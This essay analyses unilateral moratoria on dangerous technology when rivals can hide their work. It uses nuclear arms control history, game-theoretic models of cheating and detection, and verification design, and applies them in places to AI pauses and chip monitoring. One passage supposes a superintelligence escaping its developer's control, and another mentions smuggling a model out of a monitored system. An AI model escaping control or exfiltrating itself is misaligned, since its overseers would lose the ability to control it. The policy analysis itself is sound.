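# Unilateral moratoria on dangerous technology when rivals can hide their progress

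## What a unilateral moratorium is and what would count as success

In a unilateral moratorium, one party declares a halt to its own work on a dangerous technology without an agreement that binds anyone else. In the case considered here, that party, A, cannot tell whether its rival, B, has also stopped or is carrying on in secret. Governments have declared such moratoria on nuclear explosions, on making plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs, and on tests of weapons that destroy satellites, and people who worry about artificial intelligence have asked whether something similar could work there. The question is whether A's halt makes A safer, whether it affects B, and what A loses if B was working all along.

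In a 2024 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the arms control specialist Simon Cleobury describes a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities, which binds it politically but not legally. Cleobury thinks most states treat such a promise much as they would a legal duty. That seems generous, since he also grants that they can revoke it at any time. He counts China's promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons as a moratorium. But a state that promises not to use a weapon first can still improve it, and the problem between A and B is about what each is improving.

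A moratorium is conditional when the party declaring it says it will last only as long as a rival also holds back. The decision is still that party's alone. When Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, for example, he promised to hold off until 1 January 1986, and for longer if the United States also refrained. In a reciprocal pause, both parties hold back, each by its own declaration. The standard example is from 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to American tactical nuclear weapons and Gorbachev answered within a week with a list of his own. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), call this "reciprocal unilateral" disarmament. Hans Blix, in *Can arms control survive this dangerous age of war and rearmament*, recommends such parallel pledges as a more modest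 aim than a full treaty. A treaty adds a common text, legal force and, in most modern cases, verification procedures negotiated beforehand.

If only A has made a promise, B breaks no rule by working in secret, and A has no grounds for a formal complaint. B may still have reasons to hide its work, above all to keep A from resuming.

### Which activity stops

A party can halt research, testing, production or deployment, and some of these are much easier for outsiders to observe than others. A few people in an ordinary building can do research. Tests are often conspicuous. Production ties up plants and materials for years, and deployment puts finished weapons on ships or in silos. Cleobury points out that a nuclear or anti-satellite test would be an obvious breach, but that a country could secretly build up its ability to test during its moratorium, then revoke the moratorium when it was ready.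 A halt on testing doesn't prevent either side from doing this.

Production is harder to judge. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all have moratoria on making fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium at the core of a nuclear weapon. Cleobury says it is hard to know whether they have really stopped. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, are less doubtful. France dismantled its plants and invited observers. Russia and the United States shut down the reactors that made plutonium for their weapons under a bilateral agreement. Russia still runs the enrichment plants that once made uranium for bombs, but Patton and Podvig have high confidence that it is making no more because its military stock is so large. Their argument about uranium doesn't require seeing inside the plants, because it relies on Russia already having more than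 it needs. It would not work for a technology where the next improvement is always worth having.

In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow each pledged to take nuclear weapons off their surface ships, with no provision for verification. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States kept its pledge, because American military planning and procurement are open enough for any independent observer to confirm it. They think Russia probably kept its pledge too, but they are much less confident. Since the two pledges were alike, the difference in confidence comes from how much each state generally reveals about itself.

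### Hiding and checking

Concealment means hiding the existence, pace or aim of a programme. In *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (2020), a history, the former CIA analyst James Bruce divides the methods into denial, which keeps information from a rival's intelligence services, and deception, which gives them misleading information. In his best example, the Soviet Union used both. From the late 1940s it built deep underground command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, and disguised them as research facilities. A US Air Force group worked out their true purpose only in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of satellite pictures. A rival that is behind may also hide its lack of progress, and A might then abandon a useful pause for fear of a programme that hardly exists.

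What gives a programme away is its signature, some trace that an outsider can observe: a tremor, a building, a rise in power use, an odd pattern of purchases. Even the post can provide one. In the account in the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, letters from German scientists in Soviet service, and from one scientist's secretary, pointed to uranium work in or near Elektrostal, a small town east of Moscow. Programmes can also be designed around their signatures. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, warned in a letter to the security chief Lavrenti Beria that cooling towers at the first plutonium complex would give off large clouds of steam, especially in winter. A site beside a lake would need no towers, and the Soviets built by the lake. (The letter appears in Dagger and Cloak's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945-70* (2007), a blog's copy of an intelligence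 history.)

Some technology needs little disguise because it is dual use, meaning that the same equipment or work can serve civilian or military ends. For example, a satellite with a net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like one with a net for catching someone else's satellite. A may observe everything B does with such a technology and still not know what it is for.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. Patton and Podvig stress that inspections and instruments are only part of it. States monitor each other constantly, even without an agreement, though an agreement may add declarations and visits. Someone must then judge what the evidence means. That judgement is political, so the same facts can lead to a public accusation one year and a quiet consultation in another.

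National technical means are the tools a state can use to monitor a rival without the rival's help, such as its own satellites and listening posts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* notes that SALT II, the US–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, relied largely on them, and it proposes a new arrangement of the same kind. The proposal keeps the principle that neither side interferes with the other's national technical means. But a rival that has signed nothing has not accepted that principle, so A must look for B's programme while B is free to obstruct A's monitoring.

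Patton and Podvig propose a way to verify promises without a treaty, which they call demonstrative verification. The state that makes a promise arranges the proof itself. For example, a state that had promised to limit its missiles could publish a cryptographically protected declaration about its silos, use a public random number generator to choose one, and show commercial satellites that it was empty. This would help B believe that A has stopped, but A would learn nothing about B's silos unless B decided to do the same.

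### Four tests of success, and the cost

There are four things A might hope to get from a moratorium:

1. A's own danger falls.
2. B stops.
3. B slows.
4. An agreement follows.

A single moratorium can meet one of these criteria and fail the rest. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing did not stop the United States, which carried out more than 20 tests in the 19 months it lasted. But Bidgood and Revill credit it with helping to revive discussion of test limits between the two governments, and so with preparing the ground for a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. The moratorium therefore failed to change the rival's behaviour but can be called a modest success in advancing treaties.

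Part of the danger A faces comes from its own programme, through accidents, leaks, theft or misuse, and A can remove much of that part by stopping, whatever B does. The rest comes from B. A's halt may shrink B's programme, leave it unchanged or, if B sees a chance to get ahead, enlarge it. A is safer overall only if any increase in the danger from B is smaller than the danger A has removed at home.

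B stopping is the most demanding result, and it is also the hardest for A to confirm when B can hide its work. B might close a plant that A's satellites can photograph but keep a hidden laboratory open.

B may slow down for two reasons. It may feel less threatened and spend less, which requires B to notice A's halt and believe in it. Or it may have less to copy once A stops producing new results, since followers learn from leaders through publications, purchases, imitation and theft, a process called diffusion. This second effect could slow even a rival that thinks the moratorium is a trick and is racing in secret. The size of this effect depends on how much B was taking from A before the halt.

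An agreement is by far the easiest of the four to observe because it has a text and a date, which also makes it easy to overvalue. States can sign a treaty without complying with it, and a moratorium that came before a treaty may not have caused it. Even by this test, the record is mixed. Nuclear testing moratoria by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council preceded the negotiation of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force. The four moratoria on producing fissile material have failed to bring China and Pakistan, which have no such moratorium, into negotiations on a treaty to end production.

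A has to weigh whatever it gains against the lead it may lose. Suppose A is eighteen months ahead and stops for twelve. Its lead shrinks to six months if B works throughout at A's former pace, but only to twelve if B works at half that pace. Since A cannot observe B's pace, it does not know which is true and may find out only when it resumes.

How much this matters depends on the response window, the time from when B starts violating its promise, or secretly advancing if it made none, until A can no longer respond. If A has time to notice and catch up, losing its lead is a temporary setback. If not, B may achieve a breakout, a rapid move from apparent restraint to a decisive capability. A can protect itself with a hedge, the staff, facilities and research that let it restart quickly. Russia's enrichment plants would serve as one, whether or not Moscow keeps them for that purpose. But B can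 also see a hedge, and may reasonably question why A keeps it.

### What acting alone is good for

Bidgood and Revill, writing for UNIDIR, note that a government acting alone can make and carry out a decision quickly because it doesn't need a long negotiation. Unilateral measures are also flexible, since two states with quite different arsenals can each choose steps that suit them, while a treaty would need terms that fit both. They add that a step a state takes purely from self-interest can still improve relations with its rival.

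The drawbacks they list are that a rival may not reciprocate, there is no agreed verification, and the moratorium is easy to reverse. Governments have often dismissed a rival's restraint as propaganda. After Russia suspended New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, in 2023, both countries pledged to keep to its numerical limits but suspended the checks. Patton and Podvig observe that the pledge then became difficult to verify. Moratoria have also been reversed. Nikita Khrushchev halted Soviet nuclear tests in 1958 and abruptly resumed them three years later, and officials in the Reagan administration still had this in mind when Gorbachev made his offer about 25 years later.

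A wants to be able to resume work because B may be hiding its progress, but that freedom makes A's restraint less convincing. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a rival to reciprocate to choose steps that demand sacrifice and are hard to undo, but a state that suspects a hidden programme has good reason to do the opposite.

### The limits of the evidence

There are few cases. Bidgood and Revill study three, all American or Soviet, and acknowledge that this limits how far their findings generalise. They draw eight lessons, on subjects including timing, trust, leadership and domestic politics, and describe them as hypotheses. That is the best way to take them, because three cases cannot separate that many influences. The lessons are also difficult to apply to new technology, because a party gives up more when it stops short of something it badly wants, and the measures in the study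 mostly concern weapons that the pausing state already had and sometimes no longer much wanted. By 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons, the United States had a large nuclear arsenal and no compelling strategic reason to develop biological weapons further.

The cases that reach the history books are also a skewed sample. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people remember the dangerous weapons that appeared and the visible failures of arms control, but forget the technologies that nobody built. When they do remember one, they tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas concludes that we underestimate how common restraint has been. He may well be right, and he has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says that many need much more analysis. But his list is broader than moratoria. It includes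 projects that ended because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or doubts about whether they would work, and we can learn little from those about what happens when one party holds back from something it could have had while a rival may be pressing on.

Secrecy skews the sample in another direction. Historians can count only the hidden programmes exposed by spies, defectors, inspections or opened archives. If six came to light, the histories would look the same whether the true total was six or sixty. The command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo nearly went uncounted. So historians are much more likely to know about failures of secrecy than successes, and some rivals who seem to have honoured a pause may have hidden their work.

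Finally, nobody can observe what the rival would have done without the pause. After the collapse of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying them, which has since ended. Dmitry Stefanovich, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, believes that the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. Cleobury suggests that if Washington had accepted Moscow's proposal for such a moratorium, Russia might not have fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian region of Dnipro in November 2024. Either claim could be true, but neither can be tested. A rival that slows during a pause may be doing so because it is short of money or has finished what it was building.

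## How concealment changes the incentive to keep or break a pause

Whether A should pause when it cannot see B's progress depends first on what each would gain by continuing while the other pauses. Game theorists set out such choices in tables of payoffs, numbers that represent how much each party values each outcome. In two such games, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, both rivals prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but A has different reasons to worry about a hidden programme in each.

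### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party likes racing alone best of all. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to pause. If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both paused. A would still do better by continuing even if it had a spy in every one of B's laboratories, so secrecy does not cause this outcome. Spying would help A only if A could make its own restraint depend on what the spy reported.

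Now suppose the technology may cause an accident that harms both A and B, whoever builds it, and that the expected harm to each is 3 points. Subtracting 3 from each party's payoff in every outcome where at least one of them continues gives a different game.

| Assurance game | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each run off after a hare. A now wants to pause if B pauses and to continue if B continues. Let q be the probability A assigns to B pausing. Pausing is worth 3q − 3(1 − q) to A and continuing is worth 2q − 2(1 − q), so A should pause when q is above one half. Secrecy does real damage in this game, because two parties who would both rather stop may race when neither can see whether the other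 has stopped.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a shared danger. A missile mainly threatens the other side, but a superintelligence that escaped its developer's control would threaten the developer too. If that harm is large enough compared with the prize, a state could want a moratorium out of self-interest. *The Selfish Moratorium* grants that the major powers still seem to see more to gain than to lose, and that mistrust might block a mutual pause even if they changed their minds.

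Whether A should pause depends largely on how much danger a second racer adds. In the assurance table, it adds none. If it doubled the danger, a joint race would be worth −5 to each party, while A would get −3 by pausing alone, so A should pause even if it were certain that B was working in secret. Anyone who recommends an unconditional pause on grounds of shared danger therefore needs to say how much danger A's programme adds to B's.

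A cannot observe B's payoffs, and a rival in a prisoner's dilemma has reason to talk as if it were in an assurance game. B's position in the race also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race in which a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader. This restraint benefits a leader that keeps its lead, but a leader that pauses may end it by letting the laggard catch up.

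### The price of being found out

Suppose that B has said it will hold back too, and that A will resume if it finds B cheating. Let g be what B gains from a violation that A does not answer in time, c what B loses if A catches it in time, and p the probability that A does. Compared with keeping its word, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pc to B. This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

p > g/(g + c).

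In an unconditional pause, c is zero because B faces no penalty for continuing. The condition then requires p to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so no amount of monitoring will deter B. B also has no penalty to avoid by hiding its progress, so concealment matters mainly for conditional pauses and agreements. But many pauses that sound unconditional are actually conditional, because the party that declared them would resume if it discovered a hidden laboratory.

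For a worked example, let g = 10 and c = 5. A then needs a better than 0.67 chance of catching B in time. Suppose that A's monitors detect violations at a steady rate of 10 per cent a month, and that the response window is W months. The chance of catching B before the window closes is

p = 1 − exp(−0.1W).

With a window of 12 months, the chance that A detects B's cheating is 0.70, which is just enough to deter B. With 6 months it is 0.45, and B can expect to gain about 3 points by cheating. Deterrence fails in the second case because B's secret work pays off sooner, even though A's monitors are just as good and B is no more hostile. The break-even window is 11 months. To deter B with a window of 6 months, A would have to raise its detection rate to about 18 per cent a month.

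Even when the condition holds, B may cheat because it miscalculates or is desperate. At p = 0.70, a B that cheats gets away with it three times in ten. The model of an AI pause in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has the same gap between deterring cheating and preventing it.

The size of c depends on how A would actually respond to a violation. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that is deeply sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is so keen to protect the negotiating process that it hesitates to call out violations or act on them. That is a sweeping charge, but even if A acted on half the violations it found, perfect detection would still leave B with a 50% chance of escaping any response, and A would fall short of the 0.67 it needs.

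A can also raise c by giving B something to lose. *The IAEA Solution*, another study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The leader can stop sharing if the laggard breaks the pact. If this raised c from 5 to 10, the required p would fall to one half, and a window of 7 months would be enough. However, some of the shared discoveries might help with the forbidden work.

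The chance of detection also depends on how large B's violation has to be. In *Part III* of a report on AI chips with built-in monitoring, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest examining a random one in a thousand finished devices very closely. Inspectors would then have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored chips, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting a single one. They think that secretly developing a model would take a large number of doctored chips, whereas smuggling an existing model out of the monitored system might take only one. The inspections could therefore deter B from secret development while doing almost nothing to deter smuggling.

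### False alarms, repetition and good hiding places

The condition assumes that A never punishes an innocent B. Let f be the chance that it does, and suppose a wrongly accused B also loses c. Honesty now costs B fc on average, so cheating fails to pay only when

p > (g + fc)/(g + c).

With f = 0.2, the requirement rises from 0.67 to 0.73, and the 12-month window no longer deters. Coe and Vaynman (2019) leave false alarms out of their main model in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They say that a modest rate would not change their results much, but that a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

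A also has to decide how much to trust an alarm. Suppose A initially puts the chance that B is cheating at 10 per cent, and A's monitors flag 70 per cent of cheats and 20 per cent of honest rivals. An alarm raises that chance to only 28 per cent. If A resumes at every alarm, it will usually be ending a pause that B was keeping, but waiting for better evidence uses up A's response window.

A pause that continues from year to year can make cheating easier to deter, because a cheat who is caught also loses the later years of the pause. Suppose the joint pause is worth 1 point a year to B, and B values each year at nine tenths of the one before. The future years are then worth 10 points. Adding them to c, the loss of 5 points from being caught, lowers the required probability of detection, p, to 0.40. If B valued each year at only half the one before, the future years would be worth 2 points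 and would lower the required p only slightly.

A's threat to withhold future restraint works only if there are later rounds. If a breakout gives B a decisive lead, A has nothing left to withhold. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a single alarm ends the pause for good, and an honest B has a 20 per cent chance of setting one off each year. The pause will then last five years on average even if nobody cheats. A could make it last longer by forgiving some alarms, but each alarm it forgives makes cheating less risky for B.

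It is more doubtful that A has the same 10 per cent chance of detection every month, because the chance depends on how well B has hidden its work. Suppose B's scheme is equally likely to be sound, in which case A never finds it, or leaky, in which case A finds it at a rate of 20 per cent a month. The average rate is still 10 per cent, but the chance of detection within 12 months falls from 0.70 to 0.45, and it can't rise above one half however long A looks. Iraq fits this pattern better than a steady monthly rate. Coe and Vaynman recount that it went on concealing most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War of 1991, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family dispute.

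B acts on its own guesses about p and c. If A keeps its best sensors secret, B may underestimate A's ability to detect cheating, and cheat when complying would serve it better. B's government may also want to keep its word while a ministry or laboratory with less to lose from exposure continues the work.

### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

If A can't monitor B well enough on its own, the natural solution is for B to allow inspections. Coe and Vaynman start from the point that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is so rare, because a state with nothing to hide could let its rival inspect it and spare both sides the cost of an arms race.

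In their model, B can spend an amount k in each period on a secret effort to arm, which succeeds with probability λ. If the effort fails, A detects it with probability τ. A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and A can use this saving, S, to reward B for complying. Let G be the difference for B between being newly armed and being punished. If B admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

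δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k,

where δ is the weight B puts on the next period. The left side is the reward that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. To see how much the speed of secret work matters, ignore k and the discounting, and let S = 2 and G = 10. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, A must detect at least 44 per cent of failed efforts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, A must detect all of them.

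B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however great B's temptation to arm and however slow A's response. With the most thorough inspection, A would learn of any violation at once and would be no worse off militarily than without the deal. For a party that has halted its own research, this is true only if it can restart as fast as its rival.

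But inspectors may also learn where B's defences are weak or how to attack a site, and B will foresee that A may prefer using this knowledge to keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring must reveal enough to satisfy A without making it too tempting for A to strike or arm, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

In one striking case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at the presidential palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons work and protecting Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to get him overthrown, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams, so he had good reason to think that a thorough inspection might get him killed.

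Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections partly to hide a shortage of war material, a risk it could accept only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called the shortage "the bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties of the period worked because they needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain sight, so spies and newspapers could keep count.

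Careful design can sometimes ease the trade-off. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see too much. The 1987 treaty provided for more limited inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

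Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their study account for about 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. The figure shows how important these cases are, but not that the trade-off caused all of that spending. In a long rivalry such as the Cold War, the trade-off must have been only one of many causes.

### Technology that looks civilian

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes the variation to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A needs to see more when the two uses look alike, and B gives away more by letting A look when the technology is widely used. The study covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes, because some technologies changed over time.

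| | Narrow use | Use throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but A can often do without them: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Inspections are necessary, and states can tolerate them: nuclear material | A "dead zone" in which both problems are severe: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

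Satellites went from being among the easiest technologies to limit by agreement to being among the hardest. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and shipping companies had begun to rely on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted a ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed for inspection might pose an unacceptable risk.

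Nuclear material is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about the state's tanks or aircraft, and most states have been willing to admit them.

The two studies disagree about why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 while the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe point out that military missiles had meanwhile moved into silos and come to look different from space rockets, which made the same pictures easier to interpret. Both changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects by comparing only these two negotiations.

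Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and its control to face "insurmountable challenges". Their five cases are weak support for that prediction, and one of them, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, though a badly flawed one. They also rated each technology high or low themselves, already knowing the outcomes. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it also affects a unilateral pause, because a technology that hides B's progress in this way hides A's restraint just as well. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with such a technology instead, since others can see the effects. They acknowledge that this detects a violation only after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback for a technology that might cause a disaster at its first use.

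### When it is safer not to know

Some models of technology races suggest that knowing more about rivals' progress is not always better for everyone, even apart from the risk of espionage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by skimping on safety. More teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

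In a race between two teams, a team that cannot see its rival's progress must choose one level of caution for every position the rival might be in. If it learns that the rival is just behind, it knows that giving up a little safety may decide the race. If the rival also knows the race is close, it will reason the same way.

States that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less, while states that discover a narrow one have reason to compete harder, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Disclosure is therefore dangerous mainly between close rivals. The paper compares races in which no state knows any capabilities, even its own, with races in which each state knows only its own and races in which every state knows them all. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large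 difference to the chance of winning.

These models concern parties that are already racing, and their result is about knowledge of a rival's capability. A party to a pause mainly wants to know whether its rival is working on the technology at all. Inspections often reveal both, since an inspector who confirms that a laboratory is idle may also see how far it got. The missile sensor of the 1980s suggests that a check could reveal only whether B had stopped, which would support a pause without telling A that B was three months behind.

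### Acts that a cheat would avoid

A cannot observe B's intentions, so it may look for acts that would be too damaging to B if B planned to cheat. Political scientists call these costly signals. James Fearon distinguishes sinking costs, which a state incurs immediately whatever it does later, from tying hands, which harms the state only if it breaks its word. Andrew Kydd applied the idea to reassurance, arguing that a concession reassures a suspicious rival when a state that meant to exploit that rival would have hesitated to make it.

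An expensive act is good evidence that a state is keeping a pause only if a cheating state would lose much more by it than an honest one. Neither loses anything by making a speech, and both lose very little by scrapping an obsolete weapon. A cheating state also loses little by signing a treaty without inspections, as the Soviet Union showed when it joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly continued its program. Dismantling the only plant that can make a forbidden material is better evidence, because an honest state may lose some money and convenience, while a cheating state loses the whole project.

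A hidden second plant would make this signal unreliable. A should therefore give more weight to sacrifices that B could not easily have duplicated, such as giving up a scarce material or moving B's few leading specialists to other work where outsiders can see them.

A's most convincing signal would be to give up its hedge, the ability to restart. But A would then have little to threaten B with, and c would fall towards zero.

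The absence of a signal doesn't prove much either. Iraq could have signaled convincingly that it had no hidden weapons by giving inspectors full access, and senior American officials took its refusal as evidence that it had them. Some intelligence analysts suggested at the time that Saddam might also be protecting his regime. He had reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces whether or not he had weapons, so his refusal was poor evidence either way.

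## How often hidden programmes were missed, and how often they were imagined

A party watching a rival for a hidden programme can miss one that exists or believe in one that doesn't. Intelligence services have made both mistakes about nuclear weapons. How much A should infer from a report of a hidden programme, or from the absence of reports, depends on how common each mistake is.

Suppose A initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B has a hidden programme. A's intelligence services have a 60 per cent chance of finding evidence of a programme if B has one, and a 10 per cent chance of finding something that looks like evidence if B has none. Among 100 rivals like B, 30 would have programmes, and A's services would find 18 of them and miss 12. The other 70 would have none, and the services would wrongly suspect 7 and find nothing on 63. They would therefore find nothing on 75 rivals,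 12 of which have programmes, so finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden programme to 16 per cent. They would suspect 25 rivals, 18 of them correctly, so finding apparent evidence raises the probability to 72 per cent.

Finding nothing roughly halves A's estimate of the chance that B has a hidden programme, but still leaves it at about one in six. If A looked again by an independent method and again found nothing, the estimate would fall to 8 per cent. In practice the second look is rarely independent. If satellites miss a laboratory because it is in a tunnel, they will miss it next year for the same reason.

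### The misses

The figures of 60 and 10 per cent are illustrative. The history of nuclear programmes is a better guide to how long a programme can stay secret and what ends that secrecy.

| Programme | Start | Discovery | What gave it away | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | Mid-1991 | A defector, then inspectors who photographed the equipment on lorries | About 9 years |
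| Iran: Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | August 2002 | An announcement by an exile opposition group | About 2 years |
| Iran: Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | 2 to 3 years |
| Syria: reactor in the eastern desert | About 2001 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building, which Israel obtained | About 6 years |
| Argentina: enrichment plant | 1978 | November 1983 | Argentina's own announcement | About 5 years |
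| Soviet Union: first atomic bomb | 1943 | September 1949, days after the test | Radioactive dust that an American aircraft collected | Bomb came about 4 years before the expected date |

These delays are rough estimates. The three Western governments had been watching Fordow for some time before they announced it, and American analysts had noticed the Syrian building in satellite pictures without working out what it was for. It is also unclear when to start counting. Iran began work on centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in about 1985. If the count starts then, outsiders took about 17 years to find Natanz.

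Iraq was the most embarrassing case. It was enriching uranium with calutrons, huge electromagnets that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project, its wartime atomic bomb programme, and then abandoned as wasteful. Western analysts were looking for centrifuges and hardly expected anyone to revive a method from 1945. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing amiss. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) notes that monitoring concentrated on declared sites and materials, and that Iraq exposed the limits of this approach. Inspectors gained access to the rest of the country only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. If Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait, the delay in the table would be longer, perhaps much longer.

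*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of how well such systems have worked, finds that the older IAEA safeguards repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, but that the weapons programmes behind those facilities all came to light, or ended, before they had produced a bomb. This is only partly reassuring. Nuclear programmes need large plants and years of work, so A could detect one years late and still have time to respond. The same delay would be disastrous if the response window were six months.

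A defector, an exile group and someone with access to photographs gave away several of these programmes. A National Academies study of nuclear monitoring calls human sources the surest way to locate a secret store of weapons or material, and a defector also alerted the West to the scale of the Soviet biological programme. A can recruit and pay such people, but it can't count on one coming forward in any particular year of a pause.

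A government can also look directly at a hidden programme and still be fooled. Bollfrass's *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German estimates of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes. It quotes a former Argentine official, who said that an American diplomat asked to see the enrichment plant because of satellite pictures. According to the official, the Argentines staged a false visit with everything camouflaged, and the diplomat left without talking to anyone.

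India hid much less, but its 1974 test still surprised foreign intelligence agencies. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere and longer for a full-scale underground test. It gave no warning of the 1974 explosion, though it had said that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice. American and West German analysts assumed that India would not use foreign-supplied material that it had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. British analysts thought it might, but cut that judgement from the version of their assessment that they sent to allies.

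Western governments knew that the Soviet Union had a bomb programme but misjudged its speed. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted that it would take 20 years. President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it. The Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group, claims that American intelligence has never correctly predicted when a hostile state would go nuclear. That is a little unfair, since Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly warned of China's first test in 1964. But he gave the warning only about two weeks before the test, which would be too late for a country that needs years to restart a programme.

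### North Korea's two routes to a bomb

North Korea shows what can happen when a freeze covers only the part of a programme that outsiders can see. A state can get the material for a nuclear weapon by making plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the spent fuel in a chemical plant, but the reactor and the plant are both hard to hide. Or it can enrich uranium in centrifuges, which fit in an ordinary industrial hall and use little power.

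By 1994 North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for separating plutonium, and two much larger reactors under construction. That spring it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from the working reactor, and the United States considered bombing the site. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut down the working reactor and the separation plant, stopped building the larger reactors, and let IAEA inspectors stay to monitor the sealed fuel rods. In return it was to get two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

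The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, but in the late 1990s North Korea obtained centrifuges from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology abroad. In 2002 American intelligence concluded that North Korea was building an enrichment plant. That October an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang, who by the American account admitted it. North Korea later denied having admitted it. The oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. It then restarted the reactor and extracted plutonium from the fuel rods. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

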